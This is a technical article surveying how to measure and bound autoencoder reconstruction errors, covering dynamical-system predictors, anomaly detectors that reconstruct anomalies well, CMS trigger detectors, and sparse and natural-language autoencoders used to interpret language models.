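Every tested history starts from a state of zero, but a predictor in continuous use takes the last 100 steps as input, and these can start from any state. The check also gives the network exact outputs, whereas real sensors are noisy. A few more variables would fix both problems by letting the starting state vary over a box and adding a bounded error to each output.

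The check's dependence on equations is harder to remove. People often train a network on measurements because they have no accurate equations, and without them the check has nothing to compare the predictions with. Even good equations leave something out, such as a leak in the real tanks. A leak would make both the recorded history and the next level differ from what the equations give, so the result may not hold.

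### Proving upper bounds against known equations

Other methods replace the true system with something a network verifier can handle. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, divide the input region into small boxes and enclose the system's equations between two parallel linear functions in each box. Between 3.6 and 4.4, for example, √x is never above the line 2 + (x − 4)/4 and never more than 0.0027 below it. A verifier then checks the network against both functions. If it finds a violation, the program evaluates the true equations at that point. If the violation is real, the point is a counterexample; otherwise, the program splits the box.

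For a single water tank whose equation contains a square root, this method proved in seconds that a network's estimate of how fast the water level changes is within 0.007 of the true rate for all levels from 0.1 to 10. The network had three layers of 64 neurons.

Mathiesen and colleagues also checked an autoencoder that predicts 50 steps of a system with two state variables. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002. They proved that every predicted value is within 0.1 of its true value for 99.03% of the region of starting states. The 29 violations they found came from two starting states near a corner of the region, where training data are often sparse. A user can see from these results where to trust the predictions and where to retrain.

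The largest system they tackled has seven inputs. The search by Ledda and colleagues has 100, far too many to split into boxes.

In 2026, an autoencoder's worst reconstruction error became part of a larger guarantee. Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers*, estimate the full state of an oscillator from one measured quantity. The encoder turns the two state variables into a code of five numbers. During use, a simple linear equation updates the code from the measurements, and the decoder turns it back into a state. Once the effect of the initial guess has died away, the error of the estimate is at most

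L·R/a + E.

E is the worst reconstruction error, L is the decoder's Lipschitz constant, and R is the largest amount by which the encoder violates the equation it should satisfy. The designer chooses the constant a, which is the slowest rate at which old errors in the observer decay. The verifier α,β-CROWN computes upper bounds on E, L and R.

For one oscillator, E is 0.0598 and the full bound is 235.7 × 0.000513 / 1 + 0.0598 = 0.181. This bound is small compared with the state variables, which reach about 7 and 3. For another oscillator, E is 0.023 and the full bound is 0.112, but measurement noise of up to 0.033 raises the bound to 0.685.

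The proof has a gap because it applies L to the code that the observer computes, but the paper defines L only for codes that the encoder can produce. The system has two state variables and each code has five numbers, so those codes form a surface in five-dimensional space, and the observer's code will usually lie slightly off it. Bounding L over a large enough box around the surface would close the gap.

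Searching for the worst case can also help improve a model. Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, repeatedly finds the input with the largest error, adds it to the training data and retrains the model. In one test, a small network predicts the angle of a pendulum 0.1 seconds ahead, and the largest error found for angles between −π and π was 0.081 radians. Bemporad also co-developed the method that Ledda and colleagues used to train their autoencoders.

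Bemporad says that this figure is an upper bound only if the search finds the true maximum. A theorem in the paper shows that the search gets within any chosen tolerance of the maximum if it runs long enough, but not how long that takes. In the tests, the search stopped after at most 2,000 evaluations. A user who needs a certificate would still have to verify the final network, but the retraining could use any bad histories, including those Ledda and colleagues found.

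## Anomaly detectors that reconstruct anomalies well

A detector that flags inputs with large reconstruction errors misses any anomaly that its autoencoder reconstructs well. An upper bound on the error can rule out only false alarms, not these misses. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) studies detectors trained only on normal data and constructs inputs that have zero error but lie arbitrarily far from all the training data.

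### Zero error far from the data

Their proof starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses data without a neural network. PCA finds the d directions in which the data vary most and records only each input's position along them. Let V be the matrix with these directions as columns. They have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. If the data are centred on zero, the reconstruction of an input x, written as a row, is

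f(x) = xVVᵀ,

which is the closest point to x in the flat space that the d directions span. Now pick any d numbers c and let a = cVᵀ. Then

f(a) = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

so the error at a is exactly zero, however large c is. By Pythagoras, a is at least as far from a training input as it is from that input's projection onto the flat space. Bouman and Heskes start at the outer edge of the projected data and move outwards until a is further than any chosen distance from every training input.

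The same holds for a linear autoencoder, which has no activation functions. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that the best linear autoencoder projects data onto the same flat space as PCA. Its encoder is VC for some invertible matrix C and its decoder is C⁻¹Vᵀ, so C cancels and f(x) is again xVVᵀ. If the layers also add constants, these only subtract the mean of the data and add it back.

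A ReLU neuron does not necessarily prevent the problem. Bouman and Heskes consider normal data on the diagonal, where every input is a multiple of (1, 1). Suppose the data run from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). The network

h = max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1), f(x) = (h − 1, h − 1)

reconstructs them all exactly. At (1000, 1000), h is 1,001 and the output is (1000, 1000), so the error is zero although the nearest normal input is about 1,413 away. If noise moves a normal reading to (0.3, 0.5), the output is (0.4, 0.4), and the detector scores this reading as more anomalous than (1000, 1000).

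In the opposite direction the ReLU does help. At (−1000, −1000) the neuron is inactive, the output is (−1, −1), and both coordinates are off by 999. (The paper's condition on the constant inside the ReLU has a sign error. The constant must be at least minus the smallest weighted sum in the data, which is 1 here.)

### Trained networks in two dimensions

Bouman and Heskes then trained small networks that encoded each point in the plane as a single number. The points came from a single round cluster, two clusters, or a noisy parabola. They counted a reconstruction as near-perfect if its mean squared error was below 0.1.

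The ReLU networks reconstructed points almost perfectly well outside both the single cluster and the parabola. For the single cluster, errors in part of this outlying area were lower than in much of the area containing normal data. With two clusters, the networks also reconstructed points in the gap between them well.

The outlying areas arise because, beyond a certain distance in a given direction, no more neurons switch and the network is a single affine function, f(x) = Ux + B. Along a direction v, the error stays constant if Uv = v and eventually grows otherwise. Training tends to bring Uv close to v along the data, but rarely makes them equal. If Uv were 0.99v, an input with no error at the edge of the data would have to move about 45 units further out to reach a mean squared error of 0.1.

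A sigmoid network fitted the single cluster without extending beyond it, because a sigmoid levels off for large inputs. With two clusters, it produced a band between them where errors were lower than at many, but not all, normal points. Bouman and Heskes conclude that smooth activation functions are generally safer than ones with corners, like ReLU. Whether the function levels off probably matters more. The softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), is smooth but almost equal to x when x is large, so a softplus network can extrapolate as a ReLU network does.

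### Images that resemble no digit

For the image tests, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. The autoencoder compressed each image to a code of only two numbers, so they could search a grid of codes. They decoded each code into an image, ran that image through the autoencoder and recorded the reconstruction error.

An area of very low error lies around the code (−4.2, −5.2), away from the codes of the training digits. The image decoded from there shares some features with the digits but is not recognisable as any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the best-reconstructed training image had an error of 8.47. (The paper defines the error as a mean over pixels, which could not exceed 1 for these images, so the figures are probably sums.) A network trained on the digits 0 and 1 had a similar area between the two classes, which produced a blend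 of both digits with an error of 0.022, while the lowest training error was 1.61.

This autoencoder must reconstruct at least one image perfectly, so an error below that of every training image is not very surprising. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and the autoencoder is such a function because it turns images with pixels between 0 and 1 into images of the same kind. Real digits have higher errors because they contain detail that two numbers cannot encode. The important finding is therefore that the well-reconstructed image was not a digit. In another low-error area, at the edge of the 1s, the decoded images were slanted 1s, which a user would want the detector to accept.

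Whether the problem appeared depended on the choice of digits and the random seed. In some runs, the low-error areas vanished after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. For longer codes, where a grid is impractical, Bouman and Heskes suggest searching the codes with PGD.

An attacker could submit a decoded image, but ordinary faults may never look like one. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) tested more natural anomalies. They reproduced the network for the digits 4, 5 and 7 and used the other seven digits as anomalies. The AUC was 0.866, so a random anomaly had a higher error than a random normal digit about 87% of the time. The detector was therefore useful on average but missed many anomalies at any threshold that kept false alarms rare.

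The paper by Bouman and Heskes is also a chapter of Bouman's dissertation, *Rethinking Anomaly Detection* (2025). Another chapter compares detectors on real data and finds that k-nearest neighbours, one of the simplest, can detect the most common types of anomaly. This detector scores an input by its distance to nearby training inputs, so it would detect (1000, 1000).

### Pushing reconstructions away from altered inputs

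Ordinary training lowers the error on normal data and has no term that raises it anywhere else. Yamaç and colleagues add one. They alter a normal input s to get s′ and minimise

dist(f(s′), s) + max(0, α · dist(s′, s) − dist(f(s′), s′)).

The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean input, as in a denoising autoencoder. The second penalises the network if the error at s′ is less than α times the size of the alteration.

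On the digits 4, 5 and 7, the full method raised the AUC from 0.866 to 0.929. Much of this came from lengthening the code from two numbers to nine, which raised the AUC to 0.893 without the new loss. Adding the loss to that network raised it only to 0.897. The remaining gain came from training a second autoencoder on the codes of the first, together with masking and a penalty that favours sparse codes. The second autoencoder was particularly good at detecting the digit 1, which the first reconstructs well.

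The loss made a much larger difference in a test with photographs, where the detector learned from sharp images and had to flag degraded ones. A VAE did worse than chance on blurred photographs, with an average AUC of 0.133. Its squared error on the most strongly blurred ones was about a ninth of that on sharp ones, because blurred photographs contain less fine detail. Over 16 tests of noise, blur, rain and underwater images, an ordinary autoencoder had an average AUC of 0.504, and one trained with the new loss had 0.929. Training had included artificial blur and noise, but no rain or underwater images. The new loss raised the squared error on sharp photographs about 90-fold, which would matter for compression but not for detection.

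Yamaç and colleagues point out that their guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods from which altered inputs were drawn during training. Small alterations of the diagonal data would never reach (1000, 1000), so the reconstruction error there could remain zero.

### Searching for low errors during training

A normalised autoencoder looks for well-reconstructed inputs wherever they are. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, introduced it by turning the reconstruction error into a probability density,

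p(x) = exp(−error(x)/T) / Ω.

T is a constant that sets how quickly the density falls as the error grows. Ω is the exponential summed over all possible inputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training maximises the probability of the normal data.

Suppose only two inputs are possible, A and B, and only A occurs in the data. If the network reconstructs both perfectly, each has a probability of 0.5 under the model. If the error at B rises to 3, with T = 1, the probability of A rises to 0.95. This change would not lower an ordinary autoencoder's loss, which doesn't include the error at B.

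With many inputs, nobody can compute Ω directly, but its gradient requires only samples from p. Each training step lowers the error on normal inputs and raises it on sampled ones. The sampler starts at some input and repeats

x ← x − λ · ∇error(x) + noise,

where λ is the step size. This moves x towards lower errors, the opposite of the PGD searches for bad reconstructions, while the noise helps it explore.

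If the sampler starts at training inputs and takes few steps, it never reaches well-reconstructed areas far from them. Yoon and colleagues therefore first search for latent codes whose decoded images have low reconstruction errors, then start the sampler from those images. Bouman and Heskes later used a similar grid search, but Yoon and colleagues also use training to remove the failures they find.

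The table shows AUCs from their tests. In the digit tests, one digit was the anomaly and the other nine were normal. In the other two tests, the normal data were CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Anomaly | Ordinary autoencoder | VAE | Normalised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 0.131 | 0.391 | 0.919 |
| Digit 9 | 0.537 | 0.721 | 0.934 |
| Average over all ten digits | 0.677 | 0.839 | 0.955 |
| Plain grey images | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.963 |
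| House numbers | 0.175 | 0.191 | 0.920 |

The ordinary autoencoder reconstructed plain grey images better than almost all of its training photographs. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder could rebuild some unseen digits from parts of the others, since a 4 on top of a 7 looks much like a 9. When they started the sampler from training inputs instead, the average for the digits was only 0.679. The improvement therefore came from searching the latent codes, and a normalised autoencoder with a weak search is hardly better than an ordinary one.

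### Looking for new particles

Particle physicists use autoencoders to look for collisions that known physics does not explain. The CMS experiment at CERN has two autoencoder-based anomaly detectors in the first stage of its trigger, the system that selects within microseconds which collisions to keep. If a detector misses an unusual collision and no other rule selects it, the data are lost.

In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) tested a newer design on simulated jets, which are sprays of particles. The normal jets came from collisions that produce top quarks. The anomalies were hypothetical jets containing some invisible dark matter. The autoencoder received eight measurements of each jet and compressed them to six numbers.

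An ordinary autoencoder had an AUC close to 0.5, and shortening the code to as few as two numbers did not help. The AUC rose early in training, then fell back towards 0.5 as the network learned to reconstruct the anomalies too. Stopping training at the lowest error on normal jets, as is usual, would have produced a network that could not detect the anomalies.

Normalised autoencoders worked better but were hard to train. The original loss keeps falling as the errors on the sampled inputs rise, and eventually all the errors grew without limit. A modified loss stopped this, but after about 4,000 passes through the data the AUC began to fall. The area of low error had spread beyond the normal jets, but the training loss did not show this because the average errors on normal and sampled jets remained equal.

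The Wasserstein distance between the sampled jets and the normal ones rose when the AUC started to fall. It is the smallest average distance by which the sampled jets would have to move to match the normal ones. The CMS Collaboration therefore made this distance the training loss. Training became stable, and the AUCs were at least as high as those of the best normalised autoencoders. The network worked equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so detection no longer depended on compression.

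The method may be difficult to extend to images because the sampling error in the Wasserstein distance shrinks very slowly in many dimensions. With eight measurements per jet, halving the error can take 2⁸ = 256 times as many jets. The CMS Collaboration suggests averaging the distance over many one-dimensional projections instead, but has not tested this.

A more basic difficulty is that density depends on how the data are measured. Suppose the side lengths of some cubes are spread evenly between 1 and 2 metres. All sizes have the same density when measured by length, but when measured by volume, the largest cubes have a quarter of the density of the smallest, so a density threshold could flag them as anomalies. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* makes this argument in general. Yoon and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only inputs that never occur in the data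 as outliers, since these remain outliers however the data are measured.

### Proving that a region is always flagged

Samplers can miss well-reconstructed anomalies, just as gradient attacks can miss bad reconstructions. A logic solver can rule them out within a region. To bound the error from below, Böing changes the error part of the formula to require, for every coordinate i,

x_i − f_i(x) < ε and f_i(x) − x_i < ε.

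If the solver proves that no input in the region satisfies the formula, every input there has an L-infinity error of at least ε, and a detector with a threshold below ε flags them all. Any solution the solver finds is an input with an error below ε, which a detector with a threshold of ε would miss.

Most detectors use the mean squared error, so the L-infinity bound has to be converted. With 35 readings, an L-infinity error of 1 guarantees only that the mean squared error is at least 1/35, or about 0.03, because the other 34 readings may be reconstructed exactly. The solver can also handle the L1 distance, which may give a better guarantee. If the absolute errors add up to at least 35, the mean squared error is at least 1.

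A single region often contains both high and low errors. In the diagonal network, if both coordinates are between 0 and 4, the error is |x₁ − x₂|/2, which ranges from 0 to 2. With a threshold of 0.4, bounds on the error over the whole box therefore can't show that the detector flags every input or that it flags none. If the box is cut into 16 unit squares, the error is at least 0.5 throughout six of them, so the detector flags every input there. The other ten contain both flagged and unflagged inputs and need further cuts.

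Böing calls the map produced by repeated cuts an error landscape. Cuts parallel to the axes produce parts that are easy to describe. Cutting between the inputs with the largest and smallest errors instead aims to use fewer cuts. In the example, these inputs could be (4, 0) and (2, 2). The line halfway between them runs parallel to the diagonal, and every point on it has an error of 1, so this cut separates high errors from low ones.

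The computation needed to map an error landscape grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Halving a box of 35 readings once along every axis produces about 34 billion parts, each of which needs several solver runs. It is more practical to check a few regions that matter, such as small boxes around recordings of known faults.

Böing's follow-up work also maps the inputs that a detector accepts, by repeatedly finding an accepted input outside the mapped region and enlarging the region to include it. Böing expects this process to end because the training data are bounded. The diagonal network is a counterexample because it accepts every multiple of (1, 1) from −1 upwards. Trained networks rarely match the data's direction so exactly, but the accepted region could still extend far beyond the data. The user therefore has to limit the search to inputs that the sensor could produce.

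### Repairing a detector after training

If a check fails, retraining takes a lot of computation and may not fix the problem. Böing's dissertation therefore considers how to repair DEAN, an anomaly detector that combines many small submodels. The approach adapts the worst-case error to a single submodel, verifies robustness and then changes the trained model. The changes must be large enough to make the detector more robust but small enough to preserve its accuracy. Böing also describes a guarantee against false alarms for anomaly detectors, which is a proof that the score never exceeds the threshold in a region of normal inputs.

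Böing's warning that a proof describes only the autoencoder applies to all these guarantees. Whether a low score is a mistake depends on what the data represent. For example, a solver can prove that the diagonal network reconstructs (1000, 1000) perfectly. If the two numbers are temperatures from two sensors in an office, the detector has missed a fire. But if they are how many more parcels than average entered and left a warehouse in a day, the detector may have been right to accept them as a busy day.

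## Sparse autoencoders inside language models

Most people who use an autoencoder want its reconstruction or its error, but users of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly want the code, because it may show what a language model is representing. As the model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). In GPT-2, a small model, an activation has 768 numbers. A single number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, so people can't interpret the list directly. An SAE rebuilds the activation from a few features, each ideally standing for one concept, such as copyright or cell biology.

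*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual architecture. In the notation of the earlier sections, it is

h = σ(Wx + b), f(x) = Vh + c,

where x is the activation, h lists the strengths of the features, and each column of V is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. σ is often a ReLU. Two common alternatives are JumpReLU, which outputs zero until the weighted sum passes a threshold, and TopK, which keeps only the k largest values.

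An SAE's code is much longer than the activation it encodes. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-2 has 24,576 features, of which about 74 were active at a time in Ladner and Althoff's tests (*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026). Without a limit on active features, an SAE could copy its input using two features per number, since x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x), and nobody would learn anything from the code. Training therefore penalises active features or caps their number. If the cap is smaller than the number of values in the activation, the reconstructions lie in finitely many flat spaces that cannot fill a box, so the SAE cannot reconstruct every activation in the box exactly.

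### Two measures of error

The first measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

Σ‖x − f(x)‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the mean activation. StefanHex, a commenter on an online forum, warns that people use different definitions. Some divide the totals, as here, and others divide for each activation and then average. Suppose one activation has a squared error of 1 and a squared distance of 100 from the mean, and another has 0.5 and 1. The first definition gives 1.5% and the second 25.5%.

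A single direction can also dominate the total variance. Suppose one direction accounts for 80% of the variance, and an SAE reconstructs it perfectly but leaves a fifth of the remaining variance unexplained. Only 4% of the total variance is then unexplained, even though the figure for the other directions is 20%.

The second measure replaces the activation with its reconstruction and lets the language model continue. The model's loss is low when it gives the actual next token a high probability. *SharedSAE* (2026) defines the share of the loss recovered as

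(loss with x̄ − loss with f(x)) / (loss with x̄ − original loss).

A score of 1 means the loss is unchanged, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than the mean activation. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores of 0.98 to 0.997 for Gemma-2-2B, but these SAEs were hardly sparse, since they used roughly 1,000 to 2,000 features at once to reconstruct 2,304 numbers.

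High scores are easy to get because the baseline, replacing every activation with the mean, damages the model so much. If that replacement raises the loss from 2 to 10, an SAE that raises it to 2.16 still scores 0.98. Small increases in loss matter, since developers use a great deal of computation to remove them. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding by Leo Gao and colleagues that reconstruction errors can reduce performance as much as cutting the model's training computation to a tenth.

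*ScopeSAE* (2026) presents an SAE whose reconstructions lower the language model's loss when they replace its activations, because the part the SAE drops was interfering with the model's predictions. A score based on loss counts this as a gain, but for someone trying to understand the original model, it is a change in the model's behavior, just as a rise in loss would be.

### What researchers know about the errors

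In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors raise a language model's loss more than random errors of the same length, which suggested that SAEs lose something the model particularly needs. But *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that the effect disappeared in follow-up work where the random errors pointed along the difference between two real activations. A likely explanation is that changes in most directions barely affect a model's output, so an error in a random direction does unusually little harm.

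Engels and colleagues measured how well linear regressions could predict an SAE's reconstruction error from the activation alone. They collected about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, fitted the regressions to 150,000 of them and tested them on the rest. The regressions predicted 70 to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error, and 15 to 72% of the variance in the error itself. SAEs therefore miss some linear structure that they could in principle represent.

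The unpredictable part of the error may be harder to remove. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size as SAEs grew, provided the number of active features did not change. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) still lists as unresolved where the remaining error in very large SAEs comes from. Training SAEs on a specialised domain helps somewhat. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained only on clinical text left smaller errors on such text than general SAEs did, and less of the remaining error was linearly predictable.

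Lower reconstruction error does not necessarily make the features more useful. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one place in Gemma-3 1B, using 1,800 data points for each of three behaviours. Unexplained variance correlated only weakly (−0.11 to 0.03) with two kinds of error in predicting the combined effects of features. In *ReSAE* (2026), SAEs that explained less variance preserved the model's loss better when they replaced several layers at once. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that, with limited training, reconstruction error can appear to level off while the features from two training runs are barely more similar than random ones.

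A construction in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how this can happen. Suppose every activation is a multiple a·v of one direction v with length 1. Let u be a direction at right angles to v, and give the SAE two features with the directions

d₁ = 0.1v + 0.995u and d₂ = 0.1v − 0.995u.

For positive a, setting both strengths to 5a gives 5a(d₁ + d₂) = a·v. The reconstruction error is therefore zero, even though both features are almost at right angles to v. A second SAE could use a different u, and the two SAEs would then share almost no directions. A researcher who switched off d₂ to test its effect would create an error five times as long as the activation.

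### Turning activations into text

A newer kind of autoencoder uses ordinary language as its code. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) train two copies of a language model. The first receives an activation x and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens, and the second reconstructs the activation as R(z) from z alone. Training reduces the average of ‖x − R(z)‖², so the first copy learns to write texts from which the second can recover the activation.

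The networks explained 60 to 80% of the variance. An independent replication on Qwen, *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, reached 70% with a fifth of the data Anthropic used to reach 75%. Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the text means what it seems to mean, because the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the texts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is evidence against a private code.

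The texts contain false statements, for example about which historical source a passage mentions. Claims are more reliable when they describe general themes rather than details, or when they recur at neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim hurts the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to check individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the writer may infer things that the activation does not contain. Cost makes explaining every token impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

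More training does not reliably fix the texts. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained such networks on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps. Scores on all their tests of usefulness improved over the first 100 steps. After that, the texts became worse at revealing when a book was written or how the model solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, whereas *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that unsupported details increased. Bazzani and Mossing made the claims more accurate by training for 50 more steps with a reward for true statements, which shows that reconstruction alone was not a sufficient goal.

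### Bounding the worst error of a sparse autoencoder

A user can compute an SAE's error on any activation they have, so a proof is useful only for activations they have not seen. A ReLU SAE is piecewise affine, so Böing's formula could express the condition that its error exceeds some value, but the formula would have far too many cases for an exact solver. In the regions that Ladner and Althoff used for layer 6 of GPT-2, an average of about 8,400 features could be active somewhere in the region. Only about 74 were active at the original sentence, so more than 8,300 others could become active.

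Ladner and Althoff instead use a relaxation, which gives what they describe as the first formal guarantees for this kind of interpretability. Their verifier computes the range of each feature's weighted sum over a box of activations, then encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines over that range. For a sum s between −1 and 1, for instance, the ReLU lies between s/2 and s/2 + ½. Because an SAE has only one layer of ReLUs, the sloping parts of these lines combine into a single matrix M, and the error is at most the largest value of (I − M)x plus the accumulated slack.

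An SAE can copy a number x between −1 and 1 by computing max(0, x) − max(0, −x). In the verifier's bounds, the sloping parts of the two ReLUs sum to x, which cancels against the input, but each ReLU also contributes up to 0.5 of slack. The verifier therefore proves only that the error is at most 0.5, although the true error is zero. Thousands of features that can switch on or off may add far more slack.

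Checking one sentence at one layer took a median of 1.4 minutes on a laptop. The largest SAE, for Llama 3.2 1B, has 131,072 features and keeps the 32 most active. The table shows medians for its first layer, in L-infinity distance. A feature is undecided if the verifier can prove neither that it is among the 32 nor that it isn't.

| Change to the sentence | Undecided features | Largest error found by PGD | Proved bound |
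|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced by a synonym | 5,336 | 0.055 | 0.225 |
| All earlier content words replaced | 100,559 | 0.097 | 0.727 |
| Sentence rephrased | 131,037 | 0.187 | 1.935 |

As the boxes widen, the gap between the errors found by PGD search and the proven bounds grows from about 4-fold to 10-fold. On GPT-2's layer 6, the median bound was 11 for boxes that reach 0.01 to each side, 320 at 0.1, and 51,200 at 0.5. The last bound is useless, and the true worst error may be much smaller. In deeper layers, however, the errors found by PGD also rise, so the loss of accuracy there is real.

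Retraining the GPT-2 SAE to shrink the set of possible errors, much as CIVET does for VAEs, lowered the median bound by about 90% on the boxes built from sentences and reduced the number of active features from 74 to 14. But for boxes of 0.01 the bound rose from 11 to 30, probably because the retrained SAE is less accurate on ordinary activations.

Several studies have found that small changes to a text can alter which features are active, so even an accurate SAE may not give a stable reading.

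### Which activations should a proof cover?

An engineer can often state the range of a sensor's possible readings, but nobody has a comparable description of the activations that texts can produce. Ladner and Althoff take a sentence, record the activations of its paraphrases at one word, and use the smallest box that contains all of those activations.

This box is too large because it ignores how the numbers vary together. If paraphrases that raise one number always lower another, the box still includes points where both are high, and the proof has to cover them. A tighter region would contain only weighted averages of the recorded activations. That region is a polytope, so Böing's formula could describe it, but an average of two activations may still not correspond to any text.

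The box may also be too small, because an unrecorded paraphrase can fall outside it. To cover every combination of synonyms, a verifier would have to track the whole set of sentences through the language model, and its bounds become too loose as it does so. Ladner and Althoff propose checking one block of the model at a time and proving that each block's outputs stay inside the next block's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, their boxes are about five times too small for this.

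For a short list of paraphrases, a user can find the exact worst error by testing every sentence, without a proof or a box. If ten words have five options each, there are about 9.8 million sentences, and a user could run them all through a small model. With 30 such words there would be about 10²¹ sentences, and only a proof could cover them.

### A guarantee about average damage

Sampling doesn't require a box because the guarantee covers a distribution of texts. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) replaces one layer's activations with SAE reconstructions and measures the loss on web text. It mixes each prediction equally with a uniform guess to cap each loss, then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the average loss over all such texts.

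At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, reconstruction raised the loss from 5.29 to 6.21 bits per token. With 10,000 text sequences, the certificate bounds the original model's average loss at no more than 7.92 bits. Testing the model directly gives a tighter bound of 5.50 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use the SAE because they want to know whether it keeps enough information to certify the model at all. They require a bound below 16.97 bits, the loss from guessing every token uniformly.

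That standard is lenient. Layer 20 passes with enough samples, although reconstruction there adds 3.45 bits and leaves the model's top prediction unchanged only 36% of the time. Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 fail no matter how many samples are used. Some of the damage may come from the test itself, which kept the 64 largest features in every SAE regardless of how that SAE had been trained.

The same data also support a bound on the average change in loss, which is more useful to someone reading the features. At layer 30, the average change was 0.915 bits, and Hoeffding's inequality adds about 0.21 bits for sampling error. With 95% confidence, the reconstruction therefore changes the loss by less than about 1.13 bits on average over similar web text, though the change on a single text could be much larger.
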